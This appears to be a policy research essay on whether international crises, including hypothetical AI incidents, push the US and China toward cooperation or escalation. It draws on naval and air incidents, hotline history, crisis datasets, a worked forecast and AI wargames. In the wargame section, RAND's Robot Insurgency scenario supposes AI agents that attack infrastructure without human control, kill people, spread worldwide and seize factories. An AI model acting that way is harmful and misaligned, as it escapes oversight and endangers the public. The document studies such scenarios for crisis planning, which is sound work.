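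In 1968 the State Department proposed talks on safety at sea. A book review from Air University says the Soviets welcomed them, apparently because they feared a young, inexperienced officer might start a superpower showdown. Nixon's planned visit to Moscow made the negotiations more urgent. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement there on 25 May 1972 (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Under the agreement, ships must keep clear of each other and may not simulate attacks by aiming guns at the other side, and the two navies meet every year to discuss complaints.

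The agreement was easy to check because each captain could see what the other ship was doing. It also left both navies free to sail wherever they liked. Pedrozo writes that it "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour for the next forty years. This is slightly generous, since in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet coastal waters. The collisions of 1967 probably started the talks, but the agreement was also part of the wider détente of 1972, and some naval deal would have been likely in those years even without the collisions.

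China and the United States have had less success with similar rules. Their 1998 maritime agreement only arranged meetings. In 2014 China accepted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea, and the two militaries added their own rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, reports the view that confrontations continued because the two countries had different aims, with misunderstandings playing little part. China was trying to keep American forces farther from its coast. By contrast, the Soviet and American navies both sailed the world's oceans, so both gained from rules that kept those oceans open.

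American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had used faulty maps, an explanation that many Chinese people have never believed. Three days later China postponed high-level military contacts and talks on arms control, and suspended talks on human rights, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. But in September the two governments resumed negotiations over China's entry to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and they reached a deal in November. Both had badly wanted the deal before the bombing, so the crisis only delayed it. Military contacts had recovered by 2000.

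The collision near Hainan in April 2001 is better documented. A Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 about 70 miles from the island. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. US officials had complained the previous December that Chinese pilots were flying too close. Shane Osborn, who flew the EP-3, told The Wire China (2026) that a second Chinese pilot asked for permission to shoot it down and was refused. He thinks that if his crew had died, Americans might have believed that China had attacked the plane.

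For two days the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and Chinese officials argued about who had hit whom. Then Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who happened to be in Beijing, told Prueher that the Chinese would never admit fault and that he should move on. Prueher stopped arguing about blame and worked on a letter, which both sides edited line by line. In it, the United States said it was "very sorry" about Wang's death and about the plane's landing without clearance. American officials insisted this was not an apology. The Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, later wrote that China had forced Washington to hand over a letter of apology. The crew went home, but the two governments never agreed on who had caused the collision.

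Some of the recovery was grudging. China refused to base talks about the collision on the 1998 maritime agreement, which was meant for such incidents. It returned the plane in pieces and billed the United States about $1 million. Washington offered $34,567, which China rejected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). Reconnaissance flights resumed in May, and regular defence talks resumed late in 2002. By then the attacks of 11 September 2001 had turned American attention to terrorism, a shift that would probably have improved relations anyway.

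Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded US forces in the Pacific at the time, told The Wire China that Chinese pilots became much more disciplined after the collision. He thinks its overall effect was positive because it taught Beijing that a reckless junior pilot could cause serious trouble. But Kan describes dangerous harassment of American ships in 2009 and another risky interception in 2014.

### Calls that Beijing did not answer

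During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, Prueher, who then commanded US forces in the Pacific, could not phone his Chinese counterparts. He told a Chinese naval officer in 1997, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number." The two governments have since set up several hotlines, but Chinese officials have often refused or ignored American calls.

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a direct line in 1997. Chinese leaders did not answer it after the Belgrade bombing, according to Stokes and Cooper (2020) in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*. Jiang spoke to Clinton on 14 May 1999, a week after the attack, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). An American diplomat called the wait an "inexplicable delay" in testimony held by the USC U.S.-China Institute.

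On the morning of the 2001 collision, a Sunday, Prueher began trying to reach the Chinese foreign ministry. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official, recalled in an interview with ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' memories, that most senior Chinese leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. The ministry received Prueher almost 12 hours after the collision. Three days later Jiang left for Latin America, and the talks almost stopped. Prueher got some messages through with the help of two men close to Jiang, with whom he had made a point of having tea long before the crisis. On 5 April, senior officials in Washington were still struggling to communicate with their Chinese counterparts, according to the second part of The Wire China's history.

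The two militaries agreed on a telephone link of their own in 2007 and formalised it the next year. Stokes and Cooper report that they used it only four times up to 2014, and that China twice cut it for long periods in protest. It has sometimes been useful, as in autumn 2020, when America's top general used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis before the election, according to War on the Rocks. But when Austin called within hours of the balloon being shot down, the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined to speak to him, Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) reports. China's defence ministry later said that shooting the balloon down had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

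The military hotline system is slow even when Chinese officials are willing to use it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes a process in which one side gives notice, the other agrees to talk, and officials then schedule the call, with 48 hours allowed for a response. According to the study, China's defence minister has little power to decide anything because he does not sit on the commission that runs the armed forces.

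The study treats Beijing's silence as deliberate. It quotes a Chinese scholar who says China refuses or delays calls to show resolve and exert pressure. Chinese leaders also fear that a reliable hotline would encourage American surveillance flights near their coast, because Washington could use it to calm tensions after any accident. The study concludes that when Beijing does not answer, its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation.

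Calm explains Beijing's silence after the balloon incident fairly well, but in 2001 the silence came at least as much from confusion. Blair learned at a seminar several years later that officials on Hainan had sent Beijing five different accounts of the collision. Chinese participants told him that their government hadn't worked out what to do. After an AI incident, Chinese leaders would probably also receive conflicting reports, and an American president who took their silence for calm could be badly wrong.

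Some lines seem to work better. Chinese and Indian commanders on their disputed border can call each other at once, without the 48-hour procedure. In 2015 Washington and Beijing set up a direct link between the organisations that track objects in space. Before that, an American warning about a possible collision had to go through the Pentagon, the State Department and the embassy in Beijing before reaching the Chinese foreign ministry. Both links connect people who know the facts, which would be a sensible model for an AI incident channel, but neither has been tested in a dispute between Washington and Beijing as serious as those of 1999, 2001 or 2023.

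The two militaries are talking regularly again. In September 2026 they were discussing better communication channels before Xi's visit to Washington, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). Officers met in Washington on 2–3 November and considered adding crisis channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) gives a similar account. Later that month they met in Shanghai to review the 2014 rules for ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). But a 2022 Pacific Forum brief argued that Beijing treats hotlines as tools for manipulating a crisis, and that another one would therefore give false hope.

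### How the kinds of trigger compare

| Trigger | Case | Within a year | Within five years | Likely anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed spying | U-2, 1960 | Summit and disarmament talks collapse | Hotline and limited test ban, mostly for other reasons | The quarrel over Berlin |
| Exposed spying | Balloon, 2023 | Contacts freeze; presidents agree to restart them | By late 2026: a first AI meeting and regular military talks, with breaks | Talks on AI, perhaps sooner |
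| Technical leap | Soviet atomic test, 1949 | US approves work on the hydrogen bomb | Both sides test bombs using hydrogen fusion | Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb |
| Technical leap | Sputnik, 1957 | US spends more on missiles and science | Missile-gap scare; test halt from 1958 to 1961 | The test halt |
| Accident | Chernobyl, 1986 | Early-notification convention | Missile treaty, mostly for other reasons | Gorbachev's arms-control offers |
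| Near miss (disputed) | Able Archer, 1983 | Missile talks break down over new deployments | Missile treaty of 1987 | Most of the thaw under Gorbachev |
| Military incident | Naval collisions, 1967 | US prepares to propose talks | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Some naval deal during détente |
| Military incident | Belgrade bombing, 1999 | Military contacts freeze, then recover; WTO deal | China joins the WTO | The WTO deal |
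| Military incident | EP-3 collision, 2001 | Crew released; US limits military contacts | Regular defence talks resume | Warmer relations after September 2001 |

These cases give some support to the idea that accidents produce cooperation more often than exposed spying or a rival's technical lead does. None of the four spying and technical cases clearly caused an agreement. Chernobyl caused one within five months, and the naval collisions helped cause another within five years.

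But the pattern depends heavily on Chernobyl, the only one of the nine cases in which an undisputed accident quickly produced a treaty. Able Archer may have had no effect. The Walker's collisions resulted from deliberate harassment, even if nobody had planned to hit anyone. The Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision are harder still to classify. American officials considered both accidents, and on that view they show that accidents can freeze relations. Many Chinese people saw the bombing as an attack and the collision as a provocation. Removing the two cases from the accident group for that reason would make the pattern look stronger, but only because the cases would then be sorted by how angrily the victim reacted.

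Two other disasters count against the pattern. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Washington accused it of breaking the treaty against biological weapons. Investigators have not shown any hostile intent behind the Covid-19 pandemic either, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. American and Chinese officials still blamed each other's countries, and relations became much worse in 2020. Many historians and journalists have also written about Chernobyl and Cuba because something changed afterwards, and accidents that changed nothing are easier to forget.

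How much each side must give up to cooperate may matter as much as the kind of trigger. Neither the early-notification convention nor the Incidents at Sea Agreement required anyone to give up a weapon or fall behind a rival. Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have meant giving up the most powerful weapon anyone had imagined, and it never reached Moscow. On this evidence, if both governments admitted that an AI incident was an accident, it could plausibly lead to a duty to report such accidents. The nine cases offer much less reason to expect that it would stop either country from building more powerful systems.

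## Counted across many crises, does cooperation or escalation follow more often?

Nine well-known shocks are a small and unrepresentative sample. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by recording every international crisis of the past century and counting what followed. Several studies suggest that rivals who face repeated crises bargain harder each time and become more likely to go to war. Researchers know much less about how often a crisis leads to cooperation, mainly because few have measured it.

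### How crises end

The main source for this work is the ICB project, whose 512 crises include 1,131 cases of a government in crisis. *Back to the Brink* (Sweijs, Usanov and Rutten, 2016), a Dutch think-tank study, used an earlier version with about 450 crises and reports that 45% involved no violence. The rest involved anything from a border skirmish to a world war. The study argues that a crisis can take the place of a war by letting governments settle a dispute with little bloodshed. But it also warns that once a crisis has begun, each side starts to care about not losing for its own sake, even if little was at stake at first.

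The 45% isn't a rate of cooperation, because rivals can avoid violence without agreeing on anything. Brecher and Wilkenfeld sort the endings more finely:

| How the crisis ended | Example |
|---|---|
| Formal agreement, such as a treaty or ceasefire | Nicaragua and Honduras sign a pact in 1937 after a quarrel over a postage stamp |
| Semi-formal agreement, such as a letter or spoken declaration | Ecuador and Peru agree to pull forces back from their border in 1991 |
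| Tacit understanding, which nobody states or writes down | Kenya and Somalia, 1993–94 |
| Unilateral act | Israel rescues hostages from Entebbe in Uganda in 1976 |
| Imposed agreement | Lebanon has to let Palestinian fighters operate from its south in 1969 |
| The crisis fades | The Able Archer exercise ends in November 1983 |

Even a full count of these endings would not show how often crises produce cooperation. A ceasefire at the end of a war is a formal agreement, so a large share of formal agreements could reflect a large number of wars. Knowing whether the governments were satisfied with the outcome would not help much either. Brecher and Wilkenfeld record that India and Pakistan were both satisfied with the outcome of their 1965 clash over the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh on their border, but the two countries were at war over Kashmir within months.

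The project's closest measure of better relations is whether the same adversaries go five years without another crisis, which Brecher and Wilkenfeld call a reduction in tension. By this measure, tension fell between the United States and Panama after their 1964 dispute over flags in the Canal Zone. It did not fall between Israel and Egypt after the crisis that began in 1955, because the Suez war followed in 1956.

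But five quiet years may just be luck. If two rivals have a 10% chance of a crisis every year and their relationship doesn't change, they will get through five years without one 59% of the time. The measure can also miss a real improvement. Washington and Moscow were in a détente and had signed their first limits on missiles in 1972, yet the United States put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1973 over the war in the Middle East.

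Research on mediation shows that signed agreements and lasting calm can have different causes. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld et al., 2003) found that crises with a mediator more often ended in compromise and agreement, and tended to be followed by lower tension in the long run. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas et al., 2006) compared three styles of mediation in crises from 1918 to 2001: only helping the two sides communicate, proposing terms, and using rewards and threats to push the sides towards a deal. Using rewards and threats was the most effective way to get a formal agreement, but helping the sides communicate did most for lasting calm.

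These results are encouraging for anyone planning talks between Washington and Beijing, but mediators choose which disputes to enter. They may prefer those that look ready for settlement, which would make mediation seem more effective than it is. Hardly any third country could put serious pressure on both the United States and China, so a mediator in an AI crisis would mostly have to carry messages and clear up misunderstandings.

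### When the same rivals clash again

Leaders learn something about their opponent from a crisis and carry that lesson into the next one. In *When Will They Ever Learn?*, the political scientist Russell Leng (1983) compared six pairs of evenly matched states, each of which went through three successive crises. He expected leaders to interpret the outcome of their last crisis through realpolitik, the belief that a state gets its way by showing power and resolve, so a leader who had done badly would decide that he had been too soft.

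States that failed in one crisis were likely to use more coercive tactics in the next, according to the evidence summarized in *Crisis Learning Games* (Leng, 1988). Leng used game theory to show why this tends to have consequences that neither side wants. Coercion might work against an opponent who was ready to give way, but the opponent may have decided to be tougher too. The Soviet officials who said "Remember Cuba?" fit this finding well, but Khrushchev doesn't, because he became more cautious after the Cuban missile crisis.

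Six pairs of states are too few to support a firm rule, and longer histories show more variety. Leng's *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises* (2000) examines the rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. All three pairs had repeated crises, but their relations developed very differently. The superpowers reached a détente, which later broke down. Egypt and Israel made peace in 1979 after several wars. India and Pakistan were bombing each other as recently as May 2025.

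In *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?*, Michael Colaresi and William Thompson used a larger sample to ask whether each further crisis raises the odds of war. The title refers to two possible explanations for a run of crises. A "hot spot" is a quarrel so serious that it keeps producing crises and may eventually produce a war, without any one crisis causing the next. A "hot hand", like a basketball player's scoring streak, means that each crisis changes the odds for the next. They found that the risk of war between rivals rose as crises accumulated. Their companion article, *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation* (2002), explains the underlying idea that conflict works differently between rivals than between states with no history of rivalry.

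More recent work supports this. *Precrisis military hostility and escalation in international crises* (2021) links violence in a crisis to military hostility between the same states beforehand. That link is worrying for the United States and China, which have repeatedly confronted each other over Taiwan and in the air and waters near China's coast.

Hot hands and hot spots are hard to separate in historical data, however, because researchers can account for things they can measure, such as military strength or a shared border, but can't fully measure how much two governments distrust each other. An AI crisis might differ from the crises in the data because it could start with an accident that had nothing to do with the underlying quarrel. Such an accident would add little danger if hot spots explain most of the pattern, but it would leave the two countries in a worse position for the next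 crisis if hot hands do.

### Shocks at the beginning and end of long rivalries

Goertz and Diehl (1995), in *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, studied pairs of states that had threatened or fought each other for many years. They argued that these rivalries are stable and change only when something dramatic happens around them. They compared when rivalries began and ended with the dates of world wars, transfers of territory, shifts in the distribution of power, civil wars and new states' independence. They concluded that such shocks were a "modest necessary condition" for rivalries to begin and to end.

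A "modest" necessary condition is one that is usually, but not always, present when the result occurs. When a long rivalry ends, then, there has usually been a big shock, but most big shocks may leave existing rivalries as they were. The same kinds of shock also occur when rivalries begin, so a shock alone isn't enough to predict whether friendship or hostility will follow.

The shocks with the strongest effects were world wars, civil wars and independence, which are far larger than a stolen model or a collision between two aircraft. An AI breakthrough that transformed the balance of power might be comparable, but an ordinary AI incident would not be.

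Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, used a sample of 63 enduring rivalries to estimate how political shocks and other factors changed the chance that a rivalry would end at a given time. The other factors included security threats, changes of regime, democracy and the importance of the issue in dispute. His results highlighted domestic politics and the issue in dispute. A crisis might therefore matter most when it coincides with new leadership, as Chernobyl did a year after Gorbachev took power, or when the issue has already become less important to the rivals.

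### Does experience with nuclear weapons make rivals more careful?

If leaders learn restraint from dangerous technology, states that have long had nuclear weapons should behave differently from newcomers. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that in military disputes, states that had just acquired the weapons were significantly more likely to answer a challenge with one of their own, and their opponents were more likely to do the same to them. The effect reversed as states held the weapons for longer.

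The political scientist Michael Cohen offers a psychological explanation. He argues that leaders new to nuclear weapons expect to gain from making threats, and keep pushing until they come close to nuclear war. The fear they feel then makes them more cautious. His examples include Khrushchev over Berlin and Cuba, and Pakistan's Pervez Musharraf in the confrontations with India between 1999 and 2002. This caution can help only if the crisis that produces it ends without nuclear war.

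The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945 and China since 1964, so both should be well past the dangerous early years of having them. But both are new to very advanced AI. If caution comes from experience with a particular technology, their nuclear experience may not help them much in a dispute over AI.

Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear weapons prevent war. Earlier research had implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more suitable and found no significant difference, either in wars or in smaller clashes. Such an extreme estimate usually means that the sample contains almost no wars between nuclear states, so small changes in method can greatly change the result. Bell and Miller did find more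 low-level conflict between pairs in which only one state was nuclear-armed, apparently because states expand their interests after acquiring the weapons. A country that gained a large lead in AI might also become more ambitious.

Another possibility is that nuclear rivals fight in other ways. The "stability–instability paradox" is the theory that nuclear weapons make all-out war less likely but smaller conflicts more likely, because each side trusts the other not to escalate. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, tested the theory on India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each pair, they used a combination of other pairs to estimate how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons. Only one of the three cases fitted the theory's general prediction. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, think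 such studies have had mixed results because they overlook indirect conflict. They found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict.

Indirect conflict is easy to miss in a count of crises. If an AI shock led Washington and Beijing to stop threatening each other openly and act against each other through third countries instead, the count would fall even though the rivalry had not eased.

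### Why these counts do not settle the question for AI

Crises mostly happen between states that are already hostile, so comparisons between groups of states can mislead. Bailo and Goldsmith scored conflict between pairs of states from 1954 to 2010 on a scale on which the worst cases reached 7. Pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons averaged 0.25, while pairs in which neither did averaged 0.01. This 25-fold difference can't be attributed to nuclear weapons alone, because the non-nuclear group includes thousands of pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, that have almost nothing to fight about.

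The same problem affects any attempt to infer the effect of a crisis from what followed it. Suppose 30% of the pairs of states that had a crisis later fought a war, compared with 1% of those that didn't. Most of that difference could come from the quarrels that caused the crises. The proper comparison would be with equally hostile rivals that happened to avoid a crisis, and those are hard to find.

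The ICB data also miss some of the best outcomes. If officials use an incident channel to explain an accident within an hour, leaders may never fear a war, and the event won't appear in the data. The channel will appear only in the crises it failed to stop, which will make it look useless. The 86 near crises that Iakhnis and James collected fill part of this gap. *Tipping Points* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses near crises to study escalation and includes the Taiwan Strait among its examples. But even a near crisis requires leaders to have seen a threat, and many dangers are dealt with before leaders hear of them.

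Nuclear rivals are also rare, so few pairs of countries resemble the United States and China. Bailo and Goldsmith's data contain only 44 pairs of nuclear states, including allies such as France and Britain, and 25 of the pairs had no conflict at all. The 44 pairs supply about 0.2% of the observations. The United States and China had the second-highest average level of conflict among them, at 1.09, compared with 3.54 for India and Pakistan and 1.00 for the United States and the Soviet Union.

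With so few cases, a good record proves little. If 20 crises between nuclear rivals had each carried a 14% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them led to one. The actual risk may have been much lower, but 20 crises without nuclear war wouldn't be enough to establish that.

AI shocks may also differ from the crises researchers have counted. The ICB data leave out accidents such as Chernobyl, which raised no immediate threat of war. If accidents are unusually likely to bring rivals together, the data will understate cooperation. The data could also be a poor guide to a secret theft of model weights, which might put the victim in a crisis but not the thief. According to ICB, Joseph Hewitt and Wilkenfeld found that states behave significantly differently in such one-sided crises.

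For these reasons, no percentage from the historical data gives the chance that an AI crisis will lead to détente. The studies of repeated crises are more useful as a warning about which way relations may move if nobody intervenes.

### A worked forecast

This calculation uses invented numbers to show what a forecaster would need to know. Suppose that the United States and China are in a race, with a 30% chance of a crisis each year. Of these crises, 15% end in détente, 10% in conflict, and 75% with the race continuing. Assume also that there is at most one crisis a year, that only crises change relations, and that détente or conflict lasts for the rest of the period.

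- The chance of moving to détente in any year is 0.30 × 0.15, or 4.5%.
- The chance of moving to conflict is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%.
- The chance that the race continues is the remaining 92.5%.
- The chance that it continues for five years is 0.925 multiplied by itself five times, or about 68%.

The other 32% divides between détente and conflict in the ratio 15 to 10, which gives about 19% for détente and 13% for conflict. More generally, if c is the yearly chance of a crisis, d the share of crises that end in détente and w the share that end in conflict, the chance of détente within n years is:

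d ÷ (d + w) × [1 − (1 − c(d + w))ⁿ]

The chance of conflict is the same expression with w in place of the first d. The crisis rate, c, affects how soon the race ends but not the ratio between the two outcomes. If crises become twice as common, the chance of détente rises to 33% and the chance of conflict to 22%. Looking at only one of these figures could make more crises seem purely good or purely bad.

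The ratio changes only if governments respond differently. If better preparation, such as a working incident channel and a tested method of verification, led five in every 100 crises to end in détente instead of conflict, the chance of conflict over five years would fall from 13% to about 6%, even if crises remained just as common.

All this assumes that every crisis has the same odds, which the findings of Leng and of Colaresi and Thompson give good reason to doubt. To represent their findings, suppose that the first crisis has a 10% chance of ending in conflict, and that this chance rises by 10 percentage points after each crisis that leaves the race going, to 20% for the second and 30% for the third. The chance of détente stays at 15%. Horowitz and Cohen suggest the opposite possibility, that the two countries learn from each crisis. Then the chance of conflict stays at 10%, while the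 chance of détente starts at 15% and rises by 10 percentage points after each crisis.

| What happens to the odds | Yearly chance of a crisis | Détente within five years | Conflict within five years | Still racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | 30% | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| They stay the same | 60% | 33% | 22% | 44% |
| Better preparation shifts five points from conflict to détente | 30% | 26% | 6% | 68% |
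| Each crisis makes the next more dangerous | 30% | 19% | 18% | 63% |
| Each crisis makes the next more dangerous | 60% | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Each crisis makes détente more likely next time | 30% | 24% | 13% | 63% |
| Each crisis makes détente more likely next time | 60% | 48% | 21% | 31% |

*Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.*

If crises become more dangerous as they accumulate, more frequent crises make conflict more likely relative to détente. With a 30% chance of a crisis each year, détente and conflict are about equally likely. With a 60% chance, conflict is more likely, even though the first crisis is no more dangerous than before. Preventing small crises would then be valuable even if each one seemed manageable, because it would keep the two countries from reaching a more dangerous third or fourth crisis.

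Learning produces much better results, with détente more than twice as likely as conflict when crises are frequent. But doubling the number of crises still raises the chance of conflict from 13% to 21%. A government that allowed crises in the hope that both sides would learn from them would be taking a large risk. It could not know beforehand whether its rival would learn caution or, like the states in Leng's study, learn to push harder.

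## What do people decide when AI crises are simulated?

There have been hardly any AI crises between great powers, so researchers simulate them by telling a group of people that one has begun and recording what they choose to do. In the simulations published so far, American players want to work with Beijing once they learn that an AI system is attacking everyone. Players who have to negotiate a slower race with a rival team seldom reach an agreement, and those who do often cheat on it.

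### How the exercises work

Most of these simulations are tabletop exercises, like those that informed *AI 2027*. RAND runs a long series of them called "Day After AGI". Ten to 16 players spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players need no preparation. They hear a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options drawn up by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a response to the president. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from several groups that faced the same scenario.

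RAND has used this format for decades. In the exercises behind RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary information-warfare crisis during a regional conflict. Rich Girven, one of the designers of the AGI version, wrote in autumn 2025 that the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The scenarios include a Chinese crash programme to build AGI, a sudden Chinese lead in AI for cyber operations (called Cyber Surprise), and a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. RAND's reports on them share the title *Infinite Potential*, and the newest, by Sytsma (2026), covers 26 games about economic disruption.

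Everyone in a RAND session plays on the American side, so the exercises can show what American advisers might want to do, but not how Beijing would respond. Other series of exercises include a Chinese team, and their results are less encouraging.

### A deadly attack of unknown origin

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario comes closest to testing whether the cause of a disaster changes how leaders respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.

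All four groups discussed whether China was involved, because their preferred response depended on the answer. Players said that if Beijing had launched the attack, it was an act of war, and the United States should respond forcefully enough to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, Washington might need a broad coalition and would want China in it. If an AI agent had acted on its own, the United States would need China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agent spread. Players thought these responses were incompatible, since Washington could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation.

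Players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of military systems and critical infrastructure, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. But they also said they would favour more aggressive action if they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming.

A separate set of wargames found that doubt can also slow a government down. In Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri's *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, American policymakers faced deadly cyberattacks on their country. They responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. One player described having to "hurry up and wait". Harding and colleagues report that every debate came back to whether the country was at war. The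 games don't show whether, in a real emergency, uncertainty about the culprit would hold a government back more than uncertainty about the next attack would push it to hit somebody quickly.

In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, a week has passed and the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands. In all four runs, players now said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing to be in place before the crisis, so that the two governments would already be familiar with the danger.

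Every group also looked for ways to attack the agents, with suggestions ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. At least some players in each run wanted to speed up work on AI for cyberdefence. Players also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting America's weakness during the crisis. They were ready to work with Beijing but trusted it no more than before.

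This is the best evidence from any of the exercises that a common danger would make American officials want to talk to Beijing. But the players avoided the hardest problem, because they learned with certainty, within a week, that no government was behind the attack. In a real crisis, Chinese leaders would also have to conclude that the Americans were not behind it. The players also didn't have to find out whether Beijing would take their call, which it declined to do after the balloon incident of 2023. One group pointed out that rogue agents on this scale would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. That would also be a problem for an incident channel that ran over ordinary networks.

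### A Chinese crash programme and an escaped virus

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks Washington for direct support. In the six runs that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise, there was no attack, so the players had no culprit to identify, but they had to judge whether the technical claims were true. China's timetable might be unrealistic, and the company had an obvious interest in exaggerating.

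Players who heard the same briefing gave opposite advice. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's programme or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an entente, or friendly understanding, with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage tended to want more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. That belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make the military relationship with China less stable.

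This fits the bargaining model, in which the leader weighs the danger of racing against the gains from winning. The players had no agreed way to measure either, so they relied on their own judgment. A real president would hear from advisers who disagreed in the same way, and the response to a capability surprise could depend heavily on whom the president had appointed. To help American companies, players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

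In the game Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times with 119 senior officials, analysts and other experts. The players gave highest priority to defensive measures, namely better disease surveillance and earlier warning of outbreaks. They also wanted to monitor the spread of such weapons and to strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that summarises think-tank research, reports that players thought advanced AI capabilities probably couldn't be contained, and preferred measures such as expanding the supply of medical countermeasures.

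Contact with Beijing was not at the top of this list, which suggests that accidents may not naturally bring rivals together. One likely reason is that other countries learn from the accident in this story that AI can produce a dangerous virus, and some of them want one as a weapon. After Chernobyl, by contrast, no government had any reason to want an exploding reactor. Shared disease surveillance would still be a natural subject for talks, since a country can warn others of an outbreak without giving up any AI.

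| RAND scenario | Runs | Opening event | What players reached for | What their choice depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Deadly cyberattack, origin unknown | Defence, and forceful action if China was to blame; then contact with Beijing and attacks on the AI agents | Who or what was responsible |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Chinese plan to reach AGI in a year | Faster development or an entente with China | Whether being first would bring a lasting advantage, and how dangerous AGI seemed |
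| Viral Uplift | 10 | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus | Defence, above all early warning | Whether AI had transformed biological threats, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them |

### When somebody plays China

In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers began developing in Britain in 2018, two governments and two or more technology companies compete directly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had eight to 12 players, in teams that represented the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams race towards AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its AI research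 effort, and it can keep either secret. The facilitator then works out the combined results of all the teams' choices, sometimes by rolling dice.

Players rarely cooperated for long. They agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. After a treaty, the facilitator asked each team in private whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The paper gives no exact rate of cooperation, and one would be hard to calculate now because facilitators filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games.

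Success depended heavily on timing. Players often began negotiating when one side was about to finish its AI, and these hurried talks usually failed to produce terms both states could accept. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built up trust over years of game time, and agreed on strict verification. The test-ban negotiations of 1963 suggest the same lesson, though players could simulate in an afternoon the years of trust-building that real diplomats would need. Even in the best games, a dice roll usually decided whether the finished AI was safe.

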